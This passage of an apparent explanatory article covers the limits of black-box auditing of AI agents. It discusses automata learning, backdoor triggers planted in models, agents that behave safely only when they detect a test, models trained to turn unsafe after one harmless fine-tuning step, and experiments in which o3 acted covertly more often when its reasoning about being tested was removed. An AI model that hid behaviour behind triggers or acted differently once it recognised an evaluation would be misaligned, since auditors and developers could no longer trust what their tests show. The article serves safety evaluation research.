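The auditor found violations of 11 of the 20 rules, but nobody knows how many of the other nine this target would ever break, so the number it missed is unknown. The conversations also left many rules almost untested. In one evaluation, the target made 461 flight searches, six temporary reservations, three bookings and no cancellations. Even if all three bookings had complied with a rule, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the violation rate would be 63 per cent. Because the target made no cancellations, the evaluation provides no evidence that it handles them correctly.

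The trained auditor was less effective on other targets. It found eight of the 20 rules broken by a target from a different model family. On τ-bench, an existing benchmark for customer-service agents, training raised the number of broken rules found from two to three out of ten. Mishra and colleagues tested only one trained version of each auditor, so they could not measure how much the results would vary between training runs.

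Unlike black-box checking, PROBE builds no model of the states it has visited, so when a search finds nothing, an auditor cannot tell from the result which transitions remain untested.

### Active learning with restricted output

In the work closest to the classical setting, Carrasco and colleagues learned a probabilistic automaton by querying a language model directly. They combined GPT-2 with a small automaton, called a *guide*, that determines which symbols the model may produce at each point (for example, only digits). The learner sends a text and receives the probability of each permitted next symbol.

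Such restrictions give many continuations a probability of zero, and the Omit-Zero algorithm saves queries by not exploring these continuations. On random automata with about 1,000 states, it was about 24 times faster than the standard algorithm and three times faster than a version that recognised impossible strings only when it queried them.

Like the earlier algorithms for regular language models, Omit-Zero is guaranteed to find the right automaton only if a teacher answers equivalence queries correctly. GPT-2 has no such teacher, so Carrasco and colleagues took random walks through the hypothesis to find strings on which its probabilities differed from GPT-2's. They limited the learning time to 30 seconds in one experiment and 300 in another.

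They then generated 10,000 decimal numbers from GPT-2 and 10,000 from each learned automaton. When GPT-2 could use only single digits, statistical tests found no difference. With samples of this size, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares cumulative distributions, would often miss a difference of less than about two percentage points. When GPT-2 could use all 994 of its number tokens, a comparison with ten intervals found no difference, but one with 20 intervals clearly did. The automaton learned for this second setting was therefore not equivalent to GPT-2 restricted to those tokens.

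Auditing an agent would be harder. The learner had access to exact next-symbol probabilities, and GPT-2 used no tools. The guide also excluded almost everything GPT-2 could otherwise have written, so the automaton describes the model only under that restriction.

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues knew of no earlier approach that combined labelling by a language model with automata learning to model agents from their logs. Their approach, ATLAS, learns from recorded runs, as do ProbGuard and TraceToChain. PROBE interacts with an agent but learns no automaton, and Omit-Zero learns an automaton from a language model that has no tools. None of these five methods runs active learning with equivalence checks on a complete tool-using agent.

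A small experiment of this kind would be feasible. For the two-state payment model with three extra states allowed, the W-method requires 242 tests. Running each test seven times to get a majority answer would take 1,694 runs, or about 28 hours at one minute each. The auditor would need a closed test environment with a reliable reset, and the result would cover the agent's majority behaviour under one mapper.

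## What if the agent hides rare behaviour or changes after the audit?

The faulty payment assistant's flaw appears when anyone cancels three requests in a row. A developer or an attacker could choose a much less likely trigger, such as a secret phrase. The agent would then be a combination lock with the phrase as its code. If the phrase consists of four tokens picked at random from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10²⁰ possible phrases.

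Training such an agent takes little effort. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to output the label "refuse" when its system prompt announced an evaluation and "comply" when the prompt announced deployment. This took about 300 to 600 training steps on one ordinary graphics card. On user prompts that were not in the training data, the model always chose the intended label. An auditor who used only the evaluation prompt would have seen the model output "refuse" every time.

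A trigger can also arise by accident. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contain very little snow. If the car handles snow badly, snow is the trigger, and an owner in a snowy region will encounter it on nearly every trip.

### How wrong can a risk estimate be?

Srivastava compares a safe agent with an unsafe one that behaves identically except when an input contains the trigger. The trigger occurs in a share *a* of tests and a larger share *b* of real use. Every response has a loss between 0 and 1, and *L* is the average loss on trigger inputs minus the average loss on all other inputs. An agent's risk is its average loss in real use, so the two agents' risks differ by *bL*.

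Suppose an auditor draws *N* tests at random and estimates the risk from the results. Whatever method the auditor uses, the expected error for at least one of the two agents is at least

(*bL*/4)(1 − *a*)^N.

The proof uses a standard technique called the two-point method:

1. A fair coin decides which of the two agents the auditor receives.
2. With probability (1 − *a*)^N, none of the tests contains the trigger. Both agents then produce the same results, so the auditor gives the same estimate for both.
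3. For at least one agent, that estimate lies on the wrong side of the midpoint between the two risks. The coin picks this agent half the time, and the error is then at least *bL*/2.
4. Multiplying these numbers gives the bound for the average error over the two agents. The error for one of them must be at least as large as the average.

In the discussion of random testing, the faulty payment assistant makes the unapproved payment in about 0.08 per cent of sessions with the tested group of customers and 46 per cent with the other group. If an unapproved payment has a loss of 1 and everything else a loss of 0, then *L* is 1. After 530 tests, the bound is still about 0.07, so for at least one of the two assistants, correct or faulty, any method's estimate of the risk will be wrong by at least about seven percentage points on average.

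An auditor who only wants to see the trigger once, with probability 1 − η, needs about ln(1/η)/*a* random tests, where *a* is the chance that a single test hits the trigger. For a one-in-a-million trigger and a 95 per cent chance of seeing it, that is about three million tests, or 347 days at ten seconds each.

These results assume that the auditor cannot sample from real use. Five sessions from the second group of customers would have a 96 per cent chance of including an unapproved payment.

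### Do carefully chosen tests help?

The W-method and L* choose their tests instead of drawing them at random. To cover such methods, Srivastava hides the trigger so that every possible input has the same chance *a* of setting it off, and the results of earlier tests give no clue about the next one. *N* tests then find a trigger with probability at most *Na*, however cleverly the auditor chooses them. The lower bound on the error becomes

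(*aL*/4)(1 − *Na*).

This bound contains *a* instead of *b* because a trigger scattered at random over all inputs is, on average, as rare in use as in tests. For a one-in-a-million trigger and 100,000 tests, the bound is about 0.0000002 × *L*. The theorem shows that choosing tests carefully does not make such a trigger easier to find, but it does not show that the remaining risk is large. An earlier abstract by Srivastava gives a much larger bound, *bL*/16, but the full text explains why this construction cannot make the trigger much more common in use than in tests.

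The risk becomes large if someone who knows the trigger uses it deliberately. Srivastava models this with a *trapdoor one-way function*, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse without a secret key. Each input consists of a message and a code, and the agent turns unsafe if applying the function to the code gives the message. If the message and code are each 128 bits long, a random pair matches with probability 2⁻¹²⁸. Someone with the key can calculate the right code for every message, so *b* is 1. An auditor without the key has almost no chance of telling this agent from a safe one in any realistic computing time.

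The result assumes that trapdoor one-way functions exist, which nobody has proved. It also assumes that the function stays hidden inside the model, so that the auditor cannot compute it even in the easy direction. Otherwise the auditor could pick any code, calculate the matching message and send both.

Under that second assumption, a fixed 128-bit password would defeat a black-box auditor just as well, without any cryptography. *N* tests would find it with probability at most *N*/2¹²⁸. The trapdoor function mainly protects the attacker against leaks, because someone who intercepts a message and its code can only send the same pair again, whereas an intercepted password would work with any message.

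### What if the agent recognises a test?

An agent may also behave well when something suggests a test and differently when nothing does. Santos-Grueiro treats this as a problem of identification, which means asking whether the evidence singles out one policy. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The auditor observes only finitely many interaction histories.
- Policies can respond to signs that distinguish tests from real use.
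- The possible policies include two that behave identically in all the tested histories but differently elsewhere.

No test result can then show which of the two policies the agent has. This follows almost directly from the assumptions, as it did for the machine that counts its inputs. Test recognition adds a further difficulty, because more tests of the same kind do not help if they all contain the sign that the agent recognises.

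In conformance testing, a sign that the agent is being audited is an extra input that the mapper always sets to the same value. A complete test suite then covers only the agent's behaviour at that value. If the auditor knows what the sign is, the mapper can vary it like any other input. But the agent may rely on a sign that the auditor has not noticed, such as the style of the invoices or the absence of typing errors.

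Santos-Grueiro illustrates the problem by simulating two agents that cross a grid containing lava and a bridge. In the tests, blue guardrails always surround the bridge. In use, they are present only half the time. The first agent always takes a safe route, while the second takes a risky shortcut when it sees few guardrails. In 100,000 test runs each, the first agent failed 0.009 per cent of the time and the second 0.008 per cent. In use, the first failed 0.024 per cent of the time and the second 48.4 per cent. The second agent follows a simple rule about guardrails and does not need to understand what a test is.

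An agent that can learn little about whether it is being tested can change its behaviour only a little between tests and use. Santos-Grueiro proves that the probability of any action can differ between the two by at most √(2*I*), where *I* is the information, measured in natural-logarithm units, that the agent's observations carry about whether it is being tested. For this bound to guarantee a difference of at most ten percentage points, *I* must be at most 0.005, less than one per cent of what the agent would need to be certain.

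Even then, an agent that never pays without approval in tests could do so in about 1.4 per cent of real sessions. Auditors would also find it hard to establish that *I* is so small, because the agent may notice clues that their detectors miss. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) uses a similar framework but does not claim that anyone can directly measure or remove this information in practice. *The safe-to-dangerous shift is a fundamental problem for eval realism*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that black-box alignment tests are reassuring only to the extent that the model cannot reliably distinguish them from deployment.

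Experiments suggest that current models behave differently when they recognise a test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) describes a joint project with OpenAI in which researchers edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. When they removed reasoning about being tested, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent. When they inserted such reasoning, the rate fell from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. Ordinary tests would therefore have understated the problem by almost half, but they would still have revealed it, because o3, unlike the unsafe agents in the theorems, sometimes acted covertly even when it suspected a test.

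### Can a harmless update make a safe agent unsafe?

An audit can also become outdated when the agent changes. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proves that black-box tests cannot establish how a model will behave after even one more training step.

Given a list of forbidden question-answer pairs, a model is *statically aligned* if it gives none of the forbidden answers. It is *robust* to an update if it stays statically aligned after one training step of any size on the update data. Static alignment does not imply robustness, and no black-box method can certify robustness, even with unlimited queries. This theorem holds for any non-empty list and any non-empty update data, under mild technical conditions.

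The proof uses the fact that networks with different weights can produce the same outputs but respond differently to training. For example, a tiny network that multiplies its input by one weight and then by another returns the input unchanged if the weights are 1 and 1, or 10 and 0.1. A training step changes each weight in proportion to the other, so a step that changes the first pair to 1.01 and 1.01 changes the second pair to 10.001 and 0.2. The first network now multiplies its input by about 1.02, and the second by about 2.

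The same trick works in larger networks, with matrices in place of single weights. Bakman and colleagues show how to choose the matrices so that a forbidden answer appears after the update. With enough hidden units, one update can make any number of forbidden answers appear, and the number a network can hide may grow in proportion to the number of its hidden parameters.

Even a perfect teacher for L* could not solve this problem. The two networks give the same outputs on every input before the update, so an exact model of one is also an exact model of the other. The model contains no information about how training will change the weights.

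### Hidden behaviour in language models

Bakman and colleagues then trained two language models, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, to behave well at first but badly after one further training step on 32 harmless examples from the general instruction dataset Alpaca. They made separate versions for experiments on safety, honesty and privacy. The safety tests included 500 harmful requests from the AdvBench benchmark. The honesty tests used trivia questions, and the privacy tests used questions about invented authors whose details the models were supposed to have forgotten.

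| Result | Llama, before | Llama, after | Mistral, before | Mistral, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe responses to AdvBench requests | 95.4% | 8.5% | 94.8% | 4.4% |
| Correct answers to trivia questions | 54.9% | 6.2% | 61.4% | 12.6% |
| Score on questions about private details | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The original models changed little after the same update. The original Llama, for example, gave safe responses to 97.5 per cent of AdvBench requests before it and 97.3 per cent afterwards. The drop in trivia scores alone does not prove dishonesty, since a damaged model would also answer badly. But Bakman and colleagues report that the altered models remained generally capable, and the examples they give include deliberately false answers.

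The effect depended on the update data and the size of the step. After a step on other Alpaca examples, the altered Llama gave safe responses to only 9.4 per cent of the AdvBench requests. After a step on Dolly, another collection of instructions, the figure was 22.3 per cent, but after a step on mathematics problems it was 92.3 per cent. An auditor who tried only the mathematics update would have wrongly concluded that the model was robust. With steps one-tenth as large, the researchers could not produce a model that passed the tests before the update and failed them afterwards.

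To measure how much a model can hide, researchers trained Llama to reveal random sequences only after an update. They varied the number of trainable weights by adding small adapter modules of different sizes. The number of sequences Llama could hide grew roughly in proportion to the adapter's size.

An auditor can retest the model after an update, but the new result applies only to that version, and the next update may change the model's behaviour again. If updates arrive faster than the auditor can run the test suite, the auditor will never finish testing one version before the next replaces it.

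### Do typical agents resemble these worst cases?

Srivastava states that the bounds apply to models built to be as difficult as possible and do not imply that typical trained models have hidden triggers. Bakman and colleagues also do not claim that ordinary training produces models that one harmless update can make unsafe, but they consider milder versions plausible, such as a model that becomes unsafe after many harmless updates. They cite earlier work showing that overfitting a model on as few as ten harmless examples could disable its safeguards.

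The altered language models are also easier to detect than the networks in the proof, because they are not exactly equivalent to the originals. Before the update, the altered Llama gave safe responses to 92.9 per cent of the requests in one benchmark, compared with 97.0 per cent for the original. Bakman and colleagues argue that a developer who knows the benchmark can remove such differences by adding its questions to the training data. Secret or newly written tests would make the differences harder to remove.

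A trained trigger may also fail when its wording changes. When Santos-Grueiro reworded the system prompts, the model that had always chosen the intended label did so in only 459 of 2,880 cases. Only one of the 1,440 reworded deployment prompts produced "comply". A trigger tied to exact words is less likely to occur by accident in use, but also harder for an auditor to find.

Guarantees become possible again if the auditor can justify the closeness assumption, that every state of the agent lies within *k* inputs of a state the tests reach. But this limits only the number of steps in a trigger, not the number of possible inputs at each step. A secret phrase that fits into one message is a single input away from a known state, but it may be one of 10²⁰ possible messages, and a mapper with ten fixed messages will never send it.

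Assuming that the agent is simple would not solve this problem either. The result by Wu and colleagues about errors hidden in one block of inputs holds even when there are more queries than bits needed to describe the model.

Practical methods for detecting hidden triggers rely on other kinds of structure. Some look for groups of inputs that cause similar activity inside the network, and others test whether small changes to an input switch off the unusual behaviour. Srivastava's worst-case triggers have neither property, but a trigger that arose in ordinary training might have one or both.

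Monitoring the agent in use also limits how long a common trigger can remain hidden. If a trigger occurs in one per cent of real sessions, 299 randomly chosen sessions have a 95 per cent chance of including it. The auditor must still recognise the resulting behaviour, and the agent may already have caused harm by the time the auditor sees it. Monitoring cannot reveal a trigger that has not yet occurred, such as a password that an attacker has not yet used.

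### What does access to the inside of the agent change?

With access to the agent's internal activations, an auditor can train a *probe*, a small program that tries to recognise when a trigger is active. Srivastava measures its quality with a number γ, which is the share of trigger inputs that it flags plus the share of other inputs that it correctly leaves unflagged, minus one. A perfect probe has γ = 1, and random guessing gives γ = 0. To estimate the risk to within a chosen margin, with probability at least 1 − η, Srivastava's bound requires

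18 ln(12/η) / (γ² × margin²)

inputs from real use and the same number from the test distribution. If the probe is right 90 per cent of the time on both kinds of input, γ is 0.8. A margin of five percentage points at 95 per cent confidence then takes about 61,700 inputs from each source.

Rare triggers are still a problem even though the formula does not contain *a*, because the proof treats the average loss on flagged inputs as if every test input contributed to it. If the trigger occurs once in a million tests, there is only a six per cent chance that 61,700 test inputs include it, so the auditor may have no data on how harmful the triggered behaviour is. If the auditor can run the agent on inputs from real use and judge the results, 738 runs are enough to estimate the risk directly with the same margin and confidence.

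A probe may be more useful as an alarm that stops the agent before it acts on a trigger. To measure how well this works, the auditor needs examples where the trigger is known to be active. Planted triggers can supply these, but the probe may work less well on a trigger that nobody planted.

In May 2026, Apollo Research and AVERI argued that outside evaluators should have deeper access. They cited an analysis of Anthropic's model Mythos Preview, in which internal signs of test awareness appeared at a rate of 6.5 per cent, while the model mentioned being tested at a rate of only 0.8 per cent. Someone reading only the model's reasoning would therefore have missed most cases. In Mythos Preview and an earlier model, Opus 4.6, some forms of misaligned behaviour increased when Anthropic suppressed the internal representations associated with being tested.

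Apollo Research asks for several kinds of access:

- the model's unedited reasoning, to see when it mentions a test;
- its internal activations, to look for test awareness that it does not mention;
- permission to fine-tune it, which would also let an auditor apply a planned update and test the result;
- versions with fewer safeguards, to reveal tendencies that safety training may have suppressed without removing;
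- a way to suppress test awareness, if the developer uses one internally.

Apollo Research carries out such evaluations for AI companies, so it would benefit from better access. But its experiment with o3 supports the request, because the researchers had to edit the model's reasoning, which standard black-box access does not allow.

Inside access still does not prove that an agent is safe. Santos-Grueiro notes that nobody has yet established which internal features indicate that an AI model will always behave well. But inside access can improve conformance testing. An auditor could run the same test suite twice, once normally and once with test awareness suppressed. Suppose the agent's answers are repeatable, and it asks for approval in the first run but pays immediately in the second. Then the learned model from normal test conditions does not describe the agent in both settings. If the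 answers match, that is weaker evidence that the learned model does describe both, because the suppression may have been incomplete.
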